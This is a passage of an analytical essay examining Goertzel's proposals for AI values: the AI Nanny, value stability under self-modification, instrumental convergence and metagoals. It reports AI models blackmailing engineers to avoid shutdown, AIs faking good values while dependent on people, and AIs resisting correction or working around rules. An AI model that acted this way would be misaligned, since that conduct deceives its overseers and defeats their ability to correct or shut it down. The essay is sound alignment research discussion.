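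The expansion fills a gap, because an AI could satisfy the short rule by making people too docile to reject anything. But it supports Goertzel's principle less than the resemblance suggests. It includes happiness only by defining it as almost the same thing as choice. It includes growth as a way to help minds judge rules well, and only in those minds. Voluntary Joyous Growth values new patterns anywhere in the universe, including patterns that don't improve anyone's judgment.

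Smigrodzki responded by making his rule more abstract. In Goertzel's paraphrase, it now called for goals together with rules that would achieve them. Goertzel pointed out that a consistent system could meet this standard even if hardly anyone but a psychopath would accept it. By removing acceptance from the rule, Smigrodzki also removed choice, which had given the rule most of its ethical content.

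Under the principle Goertzel calls Joyous Growth Biased Voluntarism, an AI lets minds have what they choose wherever possible, and considers joy and growth only when choices conflict. Under Voluntary Joyous Growth, a large enough gain in happiness and growth can outweigh a person's choice even when nobody else objects. Joyous Growth Biased Voluntarism forbids this, but when choices conflict, it protects people no better than Goertzel's own rule for such cases. If the AI counts as a mind with choices of its own, it could create a conflict just by wanting the resources that a person uses.

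Goertzel objected to the principle by imagining a universe in which every mind chooses to live alone in a simulated world, playing video games of its own design. No mind's choices would interfere with another's, so the AI would never have a reason to consider joy or growth, even if the minds made themselves unhappy and refused to develop for eternity. He preferred the flexibility of weighing all three values together.

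A voluntarist can reply that nobody in this story has grounds for complaint, because each mind has what it chose, and that an AI that interfered for the sake of growth would be treating those minds as means to a richer universe. The story is also a problem for Goertzel's definition of happiness, by which minds with complete control of their own worlds should be happy. His objection persuades only someone who already thinks growth matters more than some people's choices.

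Yudkowsky had a different worry about putting individual choice first. An AI that extrapolated only an infant's own wishes might find no wish to become an adult, and might develop the infant into a kind of "super-infant" in a private universe. He was not sure this would be wrong, but a system of purely individual choice would settle the question permanently, while a collective one could still decide to give individuals full control later. This argument against private worlds is stronger than Goertzel's because it does not require anyone to value growth.

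### Keeping humanity as it is

Human Preservationism puts the survival of the human race above everything else. Its adherents would forbid people to become something more than human, even if every living person wanted to. Goertzel knew of no serious transhumanist who held this view, but he considered it consistent. A defender could say that one generation has no right to end a species on behalf of all the generations that would have followed. Goertzel objected that the view forces sentient beings to remain human against their will.

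Goertzel found Cautious Developmentalism more appealing. Its rule is to keep things as they are if they are basically good, and to explore changes very slowly. In the most extreme version, people alive today leave the decision about a Transcension to their descendants and only make sure they will have time to decide.

The case for it rests on the danger of new technology, which Goertzel thought might make it so easy to destroy all life on Earth that somebody of moderate intelligence would do it. He doubted that people would give up advanced technology, as the computer scientist Bill Joy had urged, because they would want the benefits of each new step. Having grown up among Marxists, he was also skeptical that culture or education could make people less destructive. Safeguards would fail if even one dangerous technology escaped them, and he could not see how to enforce them without watching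 everyone in the world. He thought altering human brains or genes was more likely to work, as was building AGIs that would manage new technologies themselves or stop people from misusing them.

### The Singularity Steward

Goertzel described a Singularity Steward, which he also called "AI Big Brother", an AGI whose job would be to stop people from misusing technology. It would be somewhat smarter than people and would aim to keep them and itself much as they are, apart from improvements such as less disease and hunger. It would study surveillance data for signs of dangerous research, and might scan brains for thoughts about building a self-modifying AI. It would make itself more intelligent only to meet an outside threat, such as an alien invasion. Goertzel thought such a machine would be much easier to build than an AI that has to keep good values while it rewrites itself.

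Goertzel described life under the Steward as a possible utopia. People with similar tastes could live together in small city-states, free from poverty and violence, and growth could continue in safe fields such as mathematics and music. The Steward and selected scientists would study Transcension technologies slowly, and would go ahead only if the vast majority of people agreed. He contrasted this with Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, in which robots place unlimited value on human happiness and none on human will. A Steward could value free will as much as happiness and step in only to prevent a catastrophe.

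Goertzel still disliked the idea, because it conflicted with his values of growth, choice and happiness. In extreme cases the Steward might alter the brains of rebellious AI researchers. He also thought that whichever government or faction built the Steward would probably use it for its own interests. A good Steward would require either better political institutions around the world or a small, well-meaning group that acted first.

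Goertzel hoped that a "Global Brain Mindplex" might help. Turchin and others had suggested that computers and communication networks could join people and AIs into a single distributed mind. In Goertzel's version, an AGI would gather the thoughts of everyone on Earth, combine them into deeper ones and return these to the public, who would respond with new thoughts. He had lost some of his enthusiasm for the idea because it seemed tame compared with a full Transcension, but he now proposed using it as a Steward that would promote Voluntary Joyous Growth while preventing a premature Transcension.

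This would give ordinary people more influence than a secret surveillance machine would. But the Mindplex would draw on humanity, whose shared beliefs Goertzel considered partly deluded. If the AGI corrected those beliefs, its own values would determine the corrections, and people would have less control than the design appears to give them.

### AI Buddha or AI Big Brother

Goertzel preferred "AI Buddha", a self-improving AI devoted to some form of Voluntary Joyous Growth, but he thought the choice between it and the Steward should depend on research. Scientists would first study AIs below the human level, as quickly as they could do so with care, because nanotechnology or genetic engineering might become dangerous in the meantime. They would present their findings to the public and try to educate as many people as possible. The next step would depend on what they had learned:

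- If self-modifying AGI looked too dangerous, for instance because such systems tended to become power-hungry, people should build a Steward and continue research very slowly.
- If the danger looked acceptable beside the other risks, they should build AGIs as fast as possible and give them the chosen values.

"In either case," he added, "Hope for the best!"

The plan leaves room for evidence against Goertzel's own preference. But he did not say how much danger would be acceptable or who would decide, and he admitted that experiments could reveal only a limited amount about a change that would overturn earlier expectations. Tests on weak AIs might also be falsely reassuring because, as Yudkowsky had argued to Goertzel, a machine may behave well only while it depends on people.

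Goertzel also had a political reason for caution. He thought a Transcension would be more likely to succeed if more people accepted it, and that more people would accept one that made every effort to let them continue their present lives. In practice, he therefore favored a mixture of Voluntary Joyous Growth and Cautious Developmentalism, though growth and choice remained his goals.

### The AI Nanny

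By 2011 Goertzel had moved closer to the Steward. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011), he wrote that a temporary guardian "might well be the best path forward for humanity". He argued that people cannot stop technology from advancing, that these advances let small groups do more and more damage, and that human institutions are increasingly unable to keep watch. He also thought that an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could reliably bring about a good Singularity. Finally, he made the value judgment that a permanent or very long ban on new technologies would be undesirable.

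The Nanny would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems everywhere and control a huge number of robots. Its built-in goals would include ending disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and blocking technologies that threatened its work. It would be strongly inclined not to change its goals, not to increase its intelligence quickly, and not to do anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would also listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its goals. Within 200 years, a number Goertzel chose for convenience, it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

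Goertzel admitted that much of his personality rebelled against the Nanny idea, and he agreed with critics who called it odious. He compared the Nanny to government, which he also found offensive but necessary. He now described Yudkowsky's proposals as extremely speculative and likely to require astounding breakthroughs in mathematics and science. He thought an AI that kept friendly values as it improved itself would be better than a Nanny, but nobody knew how to build one.

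In a 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel presented the Nanny as a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had suggested that if no Singularity happens in the next few centuries, the most likely reason is that people or AIs decide against it. Goertzel argued that a Nanny is one plausible way this could happen.

According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon doubted that the Nanny would be a shortcut, because they thought programmers would have to solve most or all of the problems of Friendly AI to make one safe. Readers disagreed about this in a LessWrong discussion, *Journal of Consciousness Studies issue on the Singularity*. One called the Nanny "FAI-complete", meaning at least as hard as Friendly AI, while another thought its limited job might make it easier to build.

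Goertzel's list of goals gives Muehlhauser and Salamon some support. The Nanny has to avoid actions that people would oppose if they knew about them, so it must predict what better-informed people would want, which is a small piece of extrapolated volition. It also has to understand what makes a death involuntary. The Nanny is easier in one respect, since it does not have to keep its values through rapid, radical changes to its own mind. But programmers might find it just as hard to correct. Goertzel answered only "Oops" when he imagined somebody discovering a fatal flaw soon after the Nanny took control.

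The 200-year limit also has a gap, because the Nanny must hand over power to a more intelligent AI but nothing on the list requires that AI to be good. Goertzel suggested that people could restart the Nanny if they still had no safe design by then. But unless its builders had written in that exception, a Nanny that resisted changes to its goals would have to give up control on schedule to whatever more intelligent AI was available.

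## Whether abstract values would survive self-modification

Goertzel's AI Buddha, unlike his AI Nanny, would have to keep its values while repeatedly redesigning its own mind. His main practical argument for Voluntary Joyous Growth is that such an AI would be more likely to keep an abstract principle than a concrete one, such as kindness to humans. He first argued this in 2002, from a theory of how minds organize themselves, and has revised the argument several times since.

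### The dual network

In books from the 1990s, Goertzel proposed that minds develop a "dual network", in which concepts form both a hierarchy, with the more abstract ones higher up, and a web in which they influence one another across levels. More abstract concepts tend to control more specific ones. For instance, the part of a mind that deals with vehicles in general probably has considerable control over the parts that deal with cars and bicycles.

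Goertzel thought values follow the same pattern, with a few broad ones near the top and specific rules below. Friendly AI, as he understood it, reverses this order by placing the concrete value of being good to humans above more general aims such as creating new ideas. He believed the dual network was an attractor for many kinds of complex systems, so an AI that kept rewriting itself would soon rearrange its values into that form, and friendliness would lose its place at the top. Starting an AI with the reversed hierarchy, he argued, was "virtually guaranteeing a total upheaval" later on.

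This argument is weak where it moves from concepts to values. A mind can classify humans as one kind of animal without caring more about animals than about humans. Parents know that their daughter is one of many children, but they don't love children in general more than they love her. Goertzel's own examples of basic human values include protecting children and valuing oneself very highly. Neither is especially abstract, yet both have stayed near the top of human values for as long as there have been people. He could answer that evolution produced these values and biology keeps them in place, while a self-modifying AI could change whatever kept its own values in place. But then the dual network is only one influence on what a mind values, and in humans it is weaker than biology.

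Goertzel also pointed to human cultures, which share broad values such as respect for human life but disagree about the rules that follow from them. This is some evidence that abstract values last longer. But the cultures share these values partly because their people have the same biology, and partly because a broad description fits more things. A country could replace all its traffic laws and still regulate traffic, which wouldn't show that the goal of regulating traffic is especially resistant to change.

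Goertzel called the dual network a hypothesis that rested on an "intuitive piecing-together" of evidence from several fields, and claimed only that his objections were at least as well founded as Yudkowsky's case. He expected the Easy values, those a program can measure mathematically, to last longest, followed by the Hard values, such as the happiness of others, then "be good to humans", and finally rules such as "abortion is wrong". He said it was "anybody's guess" whether any of them would survive.

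This ranking is awkward for Voluntary Joyous Growth, the principle he proposed two years later. He classed the creation of new patterns as an Easy value and happiness as a Hard one, and he gave some of the values that an AI would have to learn only a "modest chance" of surviving. By his own estimate, then, an AI that began with this principle could end up pursuing growth alone.

### Abstraction and universal attractors

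In the 2004 essay, Goertzel left out the dual network and claimed more generally that the more abstract a principle is, the more likely it is to survive successive self-modifications. He considered "Don't kill humans" and "Don't eat yellow snow" too specific to last, and called humaneness a "big messy habit-network". He expected the most durable abstract principles to be those related to powerful attractors in the universe at large, because the same patterns would probably arise in a self-modifying AI. He thought happiness, growth and choice were such principles.

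Goertzel gave one real argument for the claim about abstraction. A specific rule has meaning only within an ethical system, which belongs to a particular culture and set of circumstances, so the rule stops being useful when those circumstances disappear. A law of inheritance, for example, would have little use in a world where nobody died. But this argument covers only rules whose subject matter has disappeared. It doesn't show whether an AI would keep caring about a rule that still applies, such as "Don't kill humans", which applies as long as humans exist.

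Goertzel presented the rest as intuition. He called the link between abstraction and survival a "strong feeling" and said he was betting that experiments would confirm it. He also called the role of universal attractors an intuition. His conclusion about Yudkowsky's program was a strong suspicion that no AI could repeatedly make radical improvements to itself and still believe in humaneness.

Even if Goertzel was right that abstract values are more durable than concrete ones, they might not be durable enough. Suppose each rewrite has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying a concrete value and a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying an abstract one. The concrete value then has a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites, and the abstract value has a 90 percent chance. After 10,000 rewrites, the concrete value is almost certainly gone, and the abstract value's chance of survival has fallen to 37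 percent. The abstract value would last longer but would still eventually be lost, unless something lowered the risk as the AI improved or repaired the damage between rewrites.

It is also unclear what would count as a value surviving. Goertzel expected an AI to understand joy, growth and choice at first through human concepts and feelings, and to give them "other, related groundings" as the Transcension went on. An AI might keep the word "joy" each time it rewrote itself, but gradually apply it to states that no human would recognize as joyful. More abstract values leave more room for this kind of change.

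### Why an agent might keep any goal

Yudkowsky had a reason to expect Friendliness to survive self-modification. As Goertzel summarized it in 2002, an AI whose top goal is Friendliness will modify itself in ways that make it more Friendly. The reasoning applies to any agent that plans. Suppose an AI wants to protect a coral reef and considers a rewrite that would make it prefer to mine the reef for limestone. It has to judge the rewrite by its current goals, and it rejects the change because it predicts that the new version would destroy the reef.

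The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that, whatever their designers intended, rational systems have a "drive" to preserve their goals, along with drives to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources.

This reasoning applies however abstract the goal is. An AI devoted to growth would refuse to become one that preferred stillness, for the same reason the first AI refuses to become a miner. If the reasoning is sound, Friendliness is as likely to survive self-modification as Voluntary Joyous Growth, and Goertzel's objection to Friendly AI fails. Concrete goals may even have an advantage, because the AI has to predict whether its successor will still serve them, and it is easier to predict whether a reef would be alive than whether the universe would contain more joy.

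The reasoning shows that an agent would want to keep its goals, but not that it would succeed. An AI might misjudge the effects of a rewrite, or lose part of a goal by accident and then judge later changes by what was left. It might also lack a clear set of goals to judge by, as people often do. These possibilities leave room for Goertzel's view, but he would still have to show that accidents and confusion do less harm to abstract goals than to concrete ones.

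### Power without a lust for power

Many people feared that any sufficiently intelligent AI would seize all the computing power in the universe. Goertzel called this the "Megalomaniac AI" scenario and attributed the fear mainly to anthropomorphism. He granted that such an AI would be hard to stop once it got going, but he thought its basin of attraction was small, meaning that few starting points would lead to it. Programmers, he argued, would probably have to build in a lust for power explicitly.

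Goertzel added that a lust for power, once programmed in, would quite likely persist, because it is simple and abstract. His reason for trusting Voluntary Joyous Growth to last therefore applies to some terrible values too.

Omohundro's theory is a problem for the claim about the small basin. In his thought experiment, a robot has the goal of playing chess well and no built-in desire for power or survival. It still has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could then play no more chess, and a reason to acquire more computing power, because that would improve its game. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Certain intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

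Goertzel may still be right that few AIs would come to value power for its own sake. But if an AI takes control of a power station, the people who relied on it lose their electricity whether the AI wanted control for its own sake or wanted to play better chess. If resources help with most goals, many goals would lead an AI to take them. Growth is one such goal, since building new patterns takes matter and energy.

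### Goertzel's replies to Muehlhauser

Goertzel answered these arguments in his 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser. He thought Omohundro's drives would appear if distinct AIs competed for resources, because evolution would favor the AIs that had them. He doubted this would happen and suggested that minds might instead form a mindplex, a network whose members are less separate than people are. Muehlhauser replied that the argument had never required competition. He was right, since the chess robot could use more computing power even if it were the only robot in the world.

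Goertzel's stronger objection was to Bostrom's wording. Even if resources are useful for a "wide range" of goals, the particular AIs people build may not seek them, especially if engineers design those AIs with care. He said he would find the conclusion more convincing if the premise covered nearly all feasible goals, though he did not believe that stronger premise. Muehlhauser answered that intelligent systems work out plans for achieving their goals instead of following fixed rules, so an AI with a rule against some useful step would have a reason to find a way around it.

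They also disagreed about Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Goertzel allowed that this might be true but asked who cared about possibility "in principle". He proposed instead an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that in the real world a mind's level of intelligence strongly affects which goals it is likely to have. Bostrom had imagined a superintelligence that valued only calculating the digits of pi. Goertzel thought a superintelligence given such a simple goal and connected to the real world would very likely end up with a less idiotic one. A reader pointed out that some people happily spend their lives on pi, although evolution never gave them that goal.

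Muehlhauser said he still did not understand why an intelligent system would decide that its final goal was stupid and change it. Goertzel's best answer was his earlier reply about the Mickey Mouse goal, that a real mind would not run entirely on explicit goals. That means a mind's goals could drift, but it is no reason to think they would drift from a goal involving pi toward joy, growth and choice.

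### GOLEM

In the same dialogue, Goertzel pointed to a design of his own that might keep its goals. *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) describes a "meta-architecture", a framework that engineers could wrap around many different AGI systems. It includes a powerful but narrow AI that estimates probabilities. Goertzel argued, in what he called an informal but careful way, that a system built like this could preserve its initial goals while becoming radically more intelligent. He hoped it would be "probably beneficial" and "almost surely not destructive".

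Goertzel told Muehlhauser that GOLEM was more real progress toward Friendly AI than anything the Singularity Institute had published, but that it might never be feasible to build because it needed far more computing power than anyone had. If an architecture can preserve an AI's initial goals, it could presumably preserve kindness to humans as well as joy, growth and choice, so it would matter much less whether the goals were abstract.

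### Raising an AI with human values

By late 2015 Goertzel was arguing for an approach closer to the one he had once rejected. In an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he proposed two theses about AIs that start out with human values. He developed them the next year in a journal article, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*.

Goertzel's Value Learning Thesis is about an AI that grows from below human intelligence to the human level. He thought it would very likely come to hold human values sincerely if its teachers consistently showed it those values in real situations and it had little computing power beyond what it needed to do what they asked. He reasoned that human values are so complicated that pretending to have them would take more effort than having them, just as lies are harder to maintain than the truth. He also noted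 that people who live in a foreign culture often adopt its values.

The argument depends on the condition about computing power, which would probably fail when it mattered most, because an AI that improves itself will soon have computing power to spare. Pretending may also be easier than Goertzel supposed. An employee who dislikes the company can pass as loyal by behaving well when the manager is watching, without imitating a loyal colleague's whole mind.

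Goertzel's Value Evolution Thesis concerns how values change under repeated self-modification. He imagined people carefully upgrading their own brains, with friends who could undo any change that violated their shared values. Each change would seem acceptable to the person making it, but after many changes the result might seem bizarre or outrageous to their original self. He thought an AI that started with human values and improved itself just as carefully would end up with values in roughly the same range as those people's, provided that it accepted "substrate independence", the idea that a mind depends on its patterns and not on whether it runs on neurons or silicon. Small initial differences might grow into large ones, but he expected people to diverge from one another about as much as from AIs.

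With this thesis, Goertzel gave up on preserving present values. He expected them to seem archaic in 1,000 years even without AI, and called a shared path of change the only kind of human-friendliness that people could sensibly ask for. This hope is more modest than his 2004 claim, and it does not depend on the values being abstract. It would do little to reassure anyone who finds the likely outcome of human self-improvement as alarming as that of AI.

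Goertzel still suspected that nearly all superintelligent minds would in some sense converge on joy, growth and choice. But he now thought these universal values probably included many specific value systems that people today would find abhorrent. If he was right, it would matter little whether programmers gave an AI the three values at the start, because it would arrive at them anyway. The AI could also keep these values and still produce outcomes that almost nobody wants.

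### Goals about goals

More recently, Goertzel has tried to describe stable values mathematically. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, rejected the idea of making part of an AI unchangeable, because the AI could adapt its other parts to work around it or persuade people to alter it. He proposed giving the AI a "metagoal", a goal about how its goals may change. In the simplest version, each change has to be smaller than the one before:

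d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c · d(G(t), G(t−N)), where c < 1

Here G(t) is the AI's set of goals at time t, N is the interval between comparisons, and d measures how different two sets of goals are. If c is one half and the first change has a size of 8, the next must be smaller than 4, then 2, then 1. The changes shrink toward zero, and their total is less than 16. The contraction mapping theorem, which applies to such shrinking processes, suggests that the AI would settle into a stable state. Goertzel sketched this argument but did not prove it, and he expected random events to keep the goals fluctuating slightly.

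The rule makes an AI's goals stabilize, but it does not determine which goals the AI ends up with. It compares each set of goals only with the previous one, so an AI that changed a great deal early on could end up with goals very different from its original ones. Many small random changes could also add up to a large one.

Goertzel listed several other ways the rule might fail. The AI might put too little effort into the metagoal, or find a way around it. Rare catastrophes could undo years of stability, and the measure d might miss the differences that matter. He also proposed a looser metagoal that lets goals keep changing at a moderate pace. He suggested that an AI should lean toward it when it has done badly at its existing goals for a long time, which would allow an AI that kept failing to spread joy to adopt a different goal.

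In a 2026 essay, *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel asked what would happen if someone deleted the sentence that states an AI's goal. He wrote that in most current systems the goal would be gone. A person's honesty is different because it also exists in habits, memories and relationships, from which the missing part could grow back. He said that a mind "possesses" a goal when its ordinary activity regenerates the goal after damage. He compared this to recovery from brain injury, citing his mother's partner, who lost about 30 percent of her brain in a car crash and regained most of its functions within a couple of years.

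The new theory addresses accumulated losses. It measures how far an AI is from securely holding its intended goal, not just how far it has moved since the last change. Between rewrites, the AI repairs damage to the goal. If each round of repair removes more damage than the next round of changes adds, total drift stays below a fixed limit no matter how many times the AI rewrites itself. If repair falls behind, the goal can disappear in a finite number of steps, each of which looks harmless. The AI therefore has to compare repair with damage before every change, and wait if it has not yet recovered from the last one.

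This is a better account of how a value could last than anything Goertzel wrote in 2002 or 2004, but it no longer favors abstract values. The more memories, habits and connections the AI could rebuild a goal from, the better protected that goal is. His examples include honesty and "the protection of the people it serves", which is close to the kind of goal he once thought would not survive. By this reasoning, being messy might even help humaneness last, because a value with many interlocking parts can lose some and recover.

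### Training experiments in 2026

Researchers can now test whether the values they teach an AI carry over to new situations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that AI models from across the industry sometimes behaved very badly in fictional ethical dilemmas. Some blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. A year later, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of preventing this in older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score on the test but not its behavior in separate audits. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, a task quite unlike the test, reduced its own misbehavior on the test to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well.

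These results lend some support to Goertzel's view that an AI needs principles as well as verdicts on particular cases. They do not show that abstract values are more stable than concrete ones, because the successful training was about ethical problems that people face, and the experiment compared ways of teaching good conduct without testing a concrete value like kindness to humans against abstract ones like joy or growth.

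A value that carries over to new situations may not survive redesign. A medical student who learns why doctors keep secrets can apply the principle to patients her textbook never mentioned, but she may not still respect it after 30 years and three changes of career. In Kutasov and colleagues' study, people trained the models and then tested them on unfamiliar problems. The study did not test whether the models' values would survive thousands of rounds of self-modification.

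Researchers often omit even much milder tests of whether an AI's good behavior lasts. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had found ways to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, in small AI models. The researchers did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning (training by reward) on other tasks. People direct that kind of training, so surviving it is less demanding than surviving changes that an AI designs for itself.

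### The experiment Goertzel proposed

In 2004 Goertzel suggested testing his hypothesis on fairly simple AIs that could modify themselves. He did not describe a procedure, but researchers could make many copies of one system and give some an abstract value, such as increasing the variety of patterns, and others a concrete one, such as keeping a particular group of simulated creatures alive. They would train both groups equally thoroughly, let the copies rewrite themselves many times, and check each copy's behavior at intervals.

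Evidence that abstract values lasted longer than concrete ones across many systems and many pairs of values would support Goertzel. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to decide in advance which actions count as serving each value. Otherwise, an abstract value could appear to last longer simply because almost any behavior fits it. Goertzel's view would be weakened if concrete values lasted just as long, or if survival depended on how thoroughly a value was integrated into the system rather than on how abstract it was.

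Researchers could use the same copies to test his other predictions. If he was right about the dual network, systems that started with a concrete goal at the top would reorganize themselves until a more general goal controlled the concrete one. Few systems would start to gather more resources than their tasks required, if he was right about power, unless someone had programmed them to seek it.

By 2026 Goertzel was working with self-modifying agents. One of them, Max, runs on OmegaClaw, a system from his Hyperon AGI project. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes how Max related an abstract mathematical paper about honesty to his own past behavior and modified himself in response. This shows that an abstract principle can guide an AI's change to itself. But it is a single anecdote, and it leaves open whether the change would last through the next thousand self-modifications.

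Goertzel now proposes a more exact test. Researchers would copy an agent into a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and damage one of its values in controlled ways. They might delete the statement of the value, erase the memories that support it, or cut its links to action. They would measure how long the value took to recover from each amount of damage and use the results to predict its recovery from kinds of damage they had not yet tried. Goertzel wrote that the theory was done and the experiments would follow soon. Comparing abstract and concrete values in this way would test his original claim directly.

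A reader of the essay raised a problem that would remain even if the experiments went well. The measure can show that an AI has moved away from its value, but not whether the change was damage or a justified correction. An AI with a deeply rooted but mistaken value might treat its programmers' attempt to correct it as damage and restore the mistaken value.

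## Whether the three values say enough to guide an AI

Even an AI that never loses its values has to know what they require of it. In 2004, Goertzel thought his three values were clear enough for this, but programmers may need more clarity than he had in mind. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, quote the machine ethicists Michael and Susan Anderson, who warn that "there can be no vagueness in the programming of a machine."

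Goertzel knew that his terms needed defining, and his list of *Essays* includes a postscript called "Defining Growth, Joy and Choice". He defined growth in the most detail. *The Hidden Pattern* has an appendix on the mathematics of pattern, but joy and choice have no appendix.

### Growth

In Goertzel's formal definition, a pattern in something is a process that produces that thing and is simpler than it. For example, a program that prints a computer file is a pattern in the file if the program is simpler, which here means shorter, than the file. Growth is an increase in the amount and complexity of such patterns throughout the universe.

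Three files of a million digits each can serve as examples. The first is random. Any program that prints it almost certainly has to contain the whole file, so the file has no pattern, and an AI would add nothing to growth by filling a galaxy with random digits. This is the right result, because random noise is not what people mean by growth.

The second file repeats the digits 01 half a million times. A one-line program can print it, so the pattern shortens the file by nearly its whole length. An AI that cared only about how much its patterns shortened things would fill the universe with repetition. Goertzel avoided this by asking for patterns that are complex as well as plentiful. The repeated pattern is very simple, and another million digits would add nothing new.

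The third file describes wallpaper. Each of its ten thousand panels arranges the same few shapes by its own rule, which differs slightly from the rule for the panel before. Each rule is shorter than the panel it produces, so the file contains ten thousand patterns, and every one after the first develops out of an older one. The rules could also become more complicated as the wallpaper spread. An AI could cover a planet with this wallpaper without repeating a panel, and the universe would keep growing under the definition of growth.

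Goertzel had two possible answers. In 2010 he wrote that growth improves on old patterns. A year later, he wrote in *Joy, Growth and Choice (revisited, hopefully clarified)* that choice narrows growth to "interesting structures". But judging one panel better or more interesting than the last requires some standard other than the amount and complexity of pattern. A mathematician might find the wallpaper dull because it explains nothing and leads to no discoveries. The AI would need a standard like that too, and the definition doesn't supply one.

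The definition of growth also doesn't say whether exact copies count. If they do, an AI could produce unlimited growth by copying the same library over and over. If they don't, growth gives the AI no reason to keep a second copy of the library, or to keep both of two people who live very similar lives. The AI would also have to estimate growth, because mathematicians have proved that no program can find the shortest description of every file, so two careful AIs could disagree about whether the universe had grown.

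### Joy

Goertzel wanted joy for all sentient beings but was unsure how much some of them could feel. He wrote in A Cosmist Manifesto that cows, pigs and chickens have their own experiences, emotions and wills, so killing them for food is wrong by the standard of joy, growth and choice. He was not confident that killing a fish ends any more joy than picking a carrot does. He lacked energy on a vegetarian diet until he began eating fish, so he asked how much cruelty to fish a certain amount of energy was worth.

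A person can leave that question open, but an AI in charge of the oceans has to give a fish's happiness some numerical weight. Fish vastly outnumber people, so a small change in that weight could decide whether the AI looks after fish or people first.

The AI's own joy may count too. In the same book Goertzel listed joy and woe among the few emotions that any intelligent system with limited computing power is bound to feel. If the AI can feel more joy than the whole human race, it could increase total joy fastest by increasing its own. Goertzel's principle does not tell it to give its own happiness less weight than anyone else's.

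It is also unclear which part of happiness to increase. Goertzel described people with neurological disorders who recognize a sensation as pain but do not mind it, and depressed people who are happy in some sense but do not enjoy it. He also said that one part of a mind can become more unified while another falls into disorder, so joy and woe increase together. Muehlhauser and Helm report a similar split in neuroscience, where activity in certain "hedonic hotspots" adds a "pleasure gloss" to a sensation that is not pleasant in itself. A machine told to maximize this gloss could apply it to the experience of lying motionless on the ground, because that is easier to arrange than an interesting life.

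Muehlhauser and Helm test moral theories by imagining a "Golem Genie", an all-powerful being that will return in fifty years and enforce, exactly and forever, whatever principles humanity gives it. If told that only pleasure matters, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible.

Identical copies of a mind in constant bliss would not satisfy Goertzel's three values together, because constant bliss would not count as joy on his later account and the copies would add little growth. David Pearce makes a related argument in the excerpt that Qualia Computing published: uniform pleasure is incompatible with intelligence, because an intelligent mind has to respond differently to better and worse conditions. An AI that wanted discoveries would therefore have a reason to keep minds capable of making them.

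But the genie could adapt by giving each tiny mind a slightly different puzzle, letting it enjoy solving it, letting it choose which of two puzzles to try next, and then erasing its memory so that the next solution was just as exciting. No two minds would be the same, each would feel its order increase, and each would make choices. A trillion of them might contain more total joy than all of humanity.

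Whether a large number of tiny puzzle-solving minds would outweigh people depends on how much more a deep joy counts than a shallow one. Goertzel thought people could feel deeper joy than pigs or trilobites, which suggests that he would give depth considerable weight. He never said how many puzzle-solvers it would take to equal one person falling in love. If no number would be enough, then the happiness of any number of simple animals could never outweigh that of a single person either.

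### Choice

An AI meant to give people what they choose could instead get them to choose what is easy to provide. Muehlhauser and Helm raise this problem for machines that maximize the satisfaction of human desires. People's preferences are inconsistent, and one person's often conflict with another's, so no world can satisfy all of them. A machine might achieve more satisfaction by rewiring everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom they quote, warned against an AI that fulfills people's values by changing those values.

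Forced rewiring would violate Goertzel's principle, at least at first, because nobody chose it. He also disapproved of deception. In 2004 he doubted that anyone could guarantee people the chance to go on living as they do after a Transcension. He saw three ways to proceed without a guarantee:

- lie to people about it;
- try to convince them that the risk is acceptable;
- go ahead against most people's will.

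He thought the second was the most ethical because it respected free choice.

However, persuasion by a superhuman AI may not leave people much freedom. An AI that understood a man's fears and hopes far better than he did could perhaps lead him to almost any conclusion by telling him only true things in the right order. He might still have the "natural autonomy" that Goertzel later adopted from Henrik Walter, since he could explain his decision and would identify with it. A woman whose AI tutors had taught her from childhood to want a private simulated world might have it too.

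People are also poor judges of where their choices come from. In an experiment that Muehlhauser and Helm describe, researchers showed men photographs of two women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph, sometimes secretly swapping it for the other one, and asked the men to explain their choice. Very few noticed the swap, and the rest readily explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. Some said they liked her smile, though the woman they had actually chosen had a solemn face. A person's sincere belief that he chose freely is therefore weak evidence that an AI didn't influence his choice.

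The AI could not solve this by refusing to influence anyone. If it runs the schools, plans the cities or answers people's questions, it shapes what they want whether it means to or not. It needs a rule that separates acceptable influence from manipulation. The rule could allow only influence that people would approve of if they knew about it beforehand, which resembles a restriction Goertzel later put on his AI Nanny. Such a rule would forbid secret conditioning and permit ordinary teaching. But it adds to the principle, and to apply it an AI would have to predict what better-informed people would want, as in Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition.

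### Weighing the values

Defining the values clearly would still not settle how much of one to give up for another. In this invented example, an AI can bring about one of three futures and scores each from 0 to 10 for joy, growth and choice. In the first, it replaces humans with new minds that are happier and more creative. In the second, humans and AIs share a world. In the third, every human lives alone in a private simulation. The last three columns show the weighted averages, with the weights in the order joy, growth, choice.

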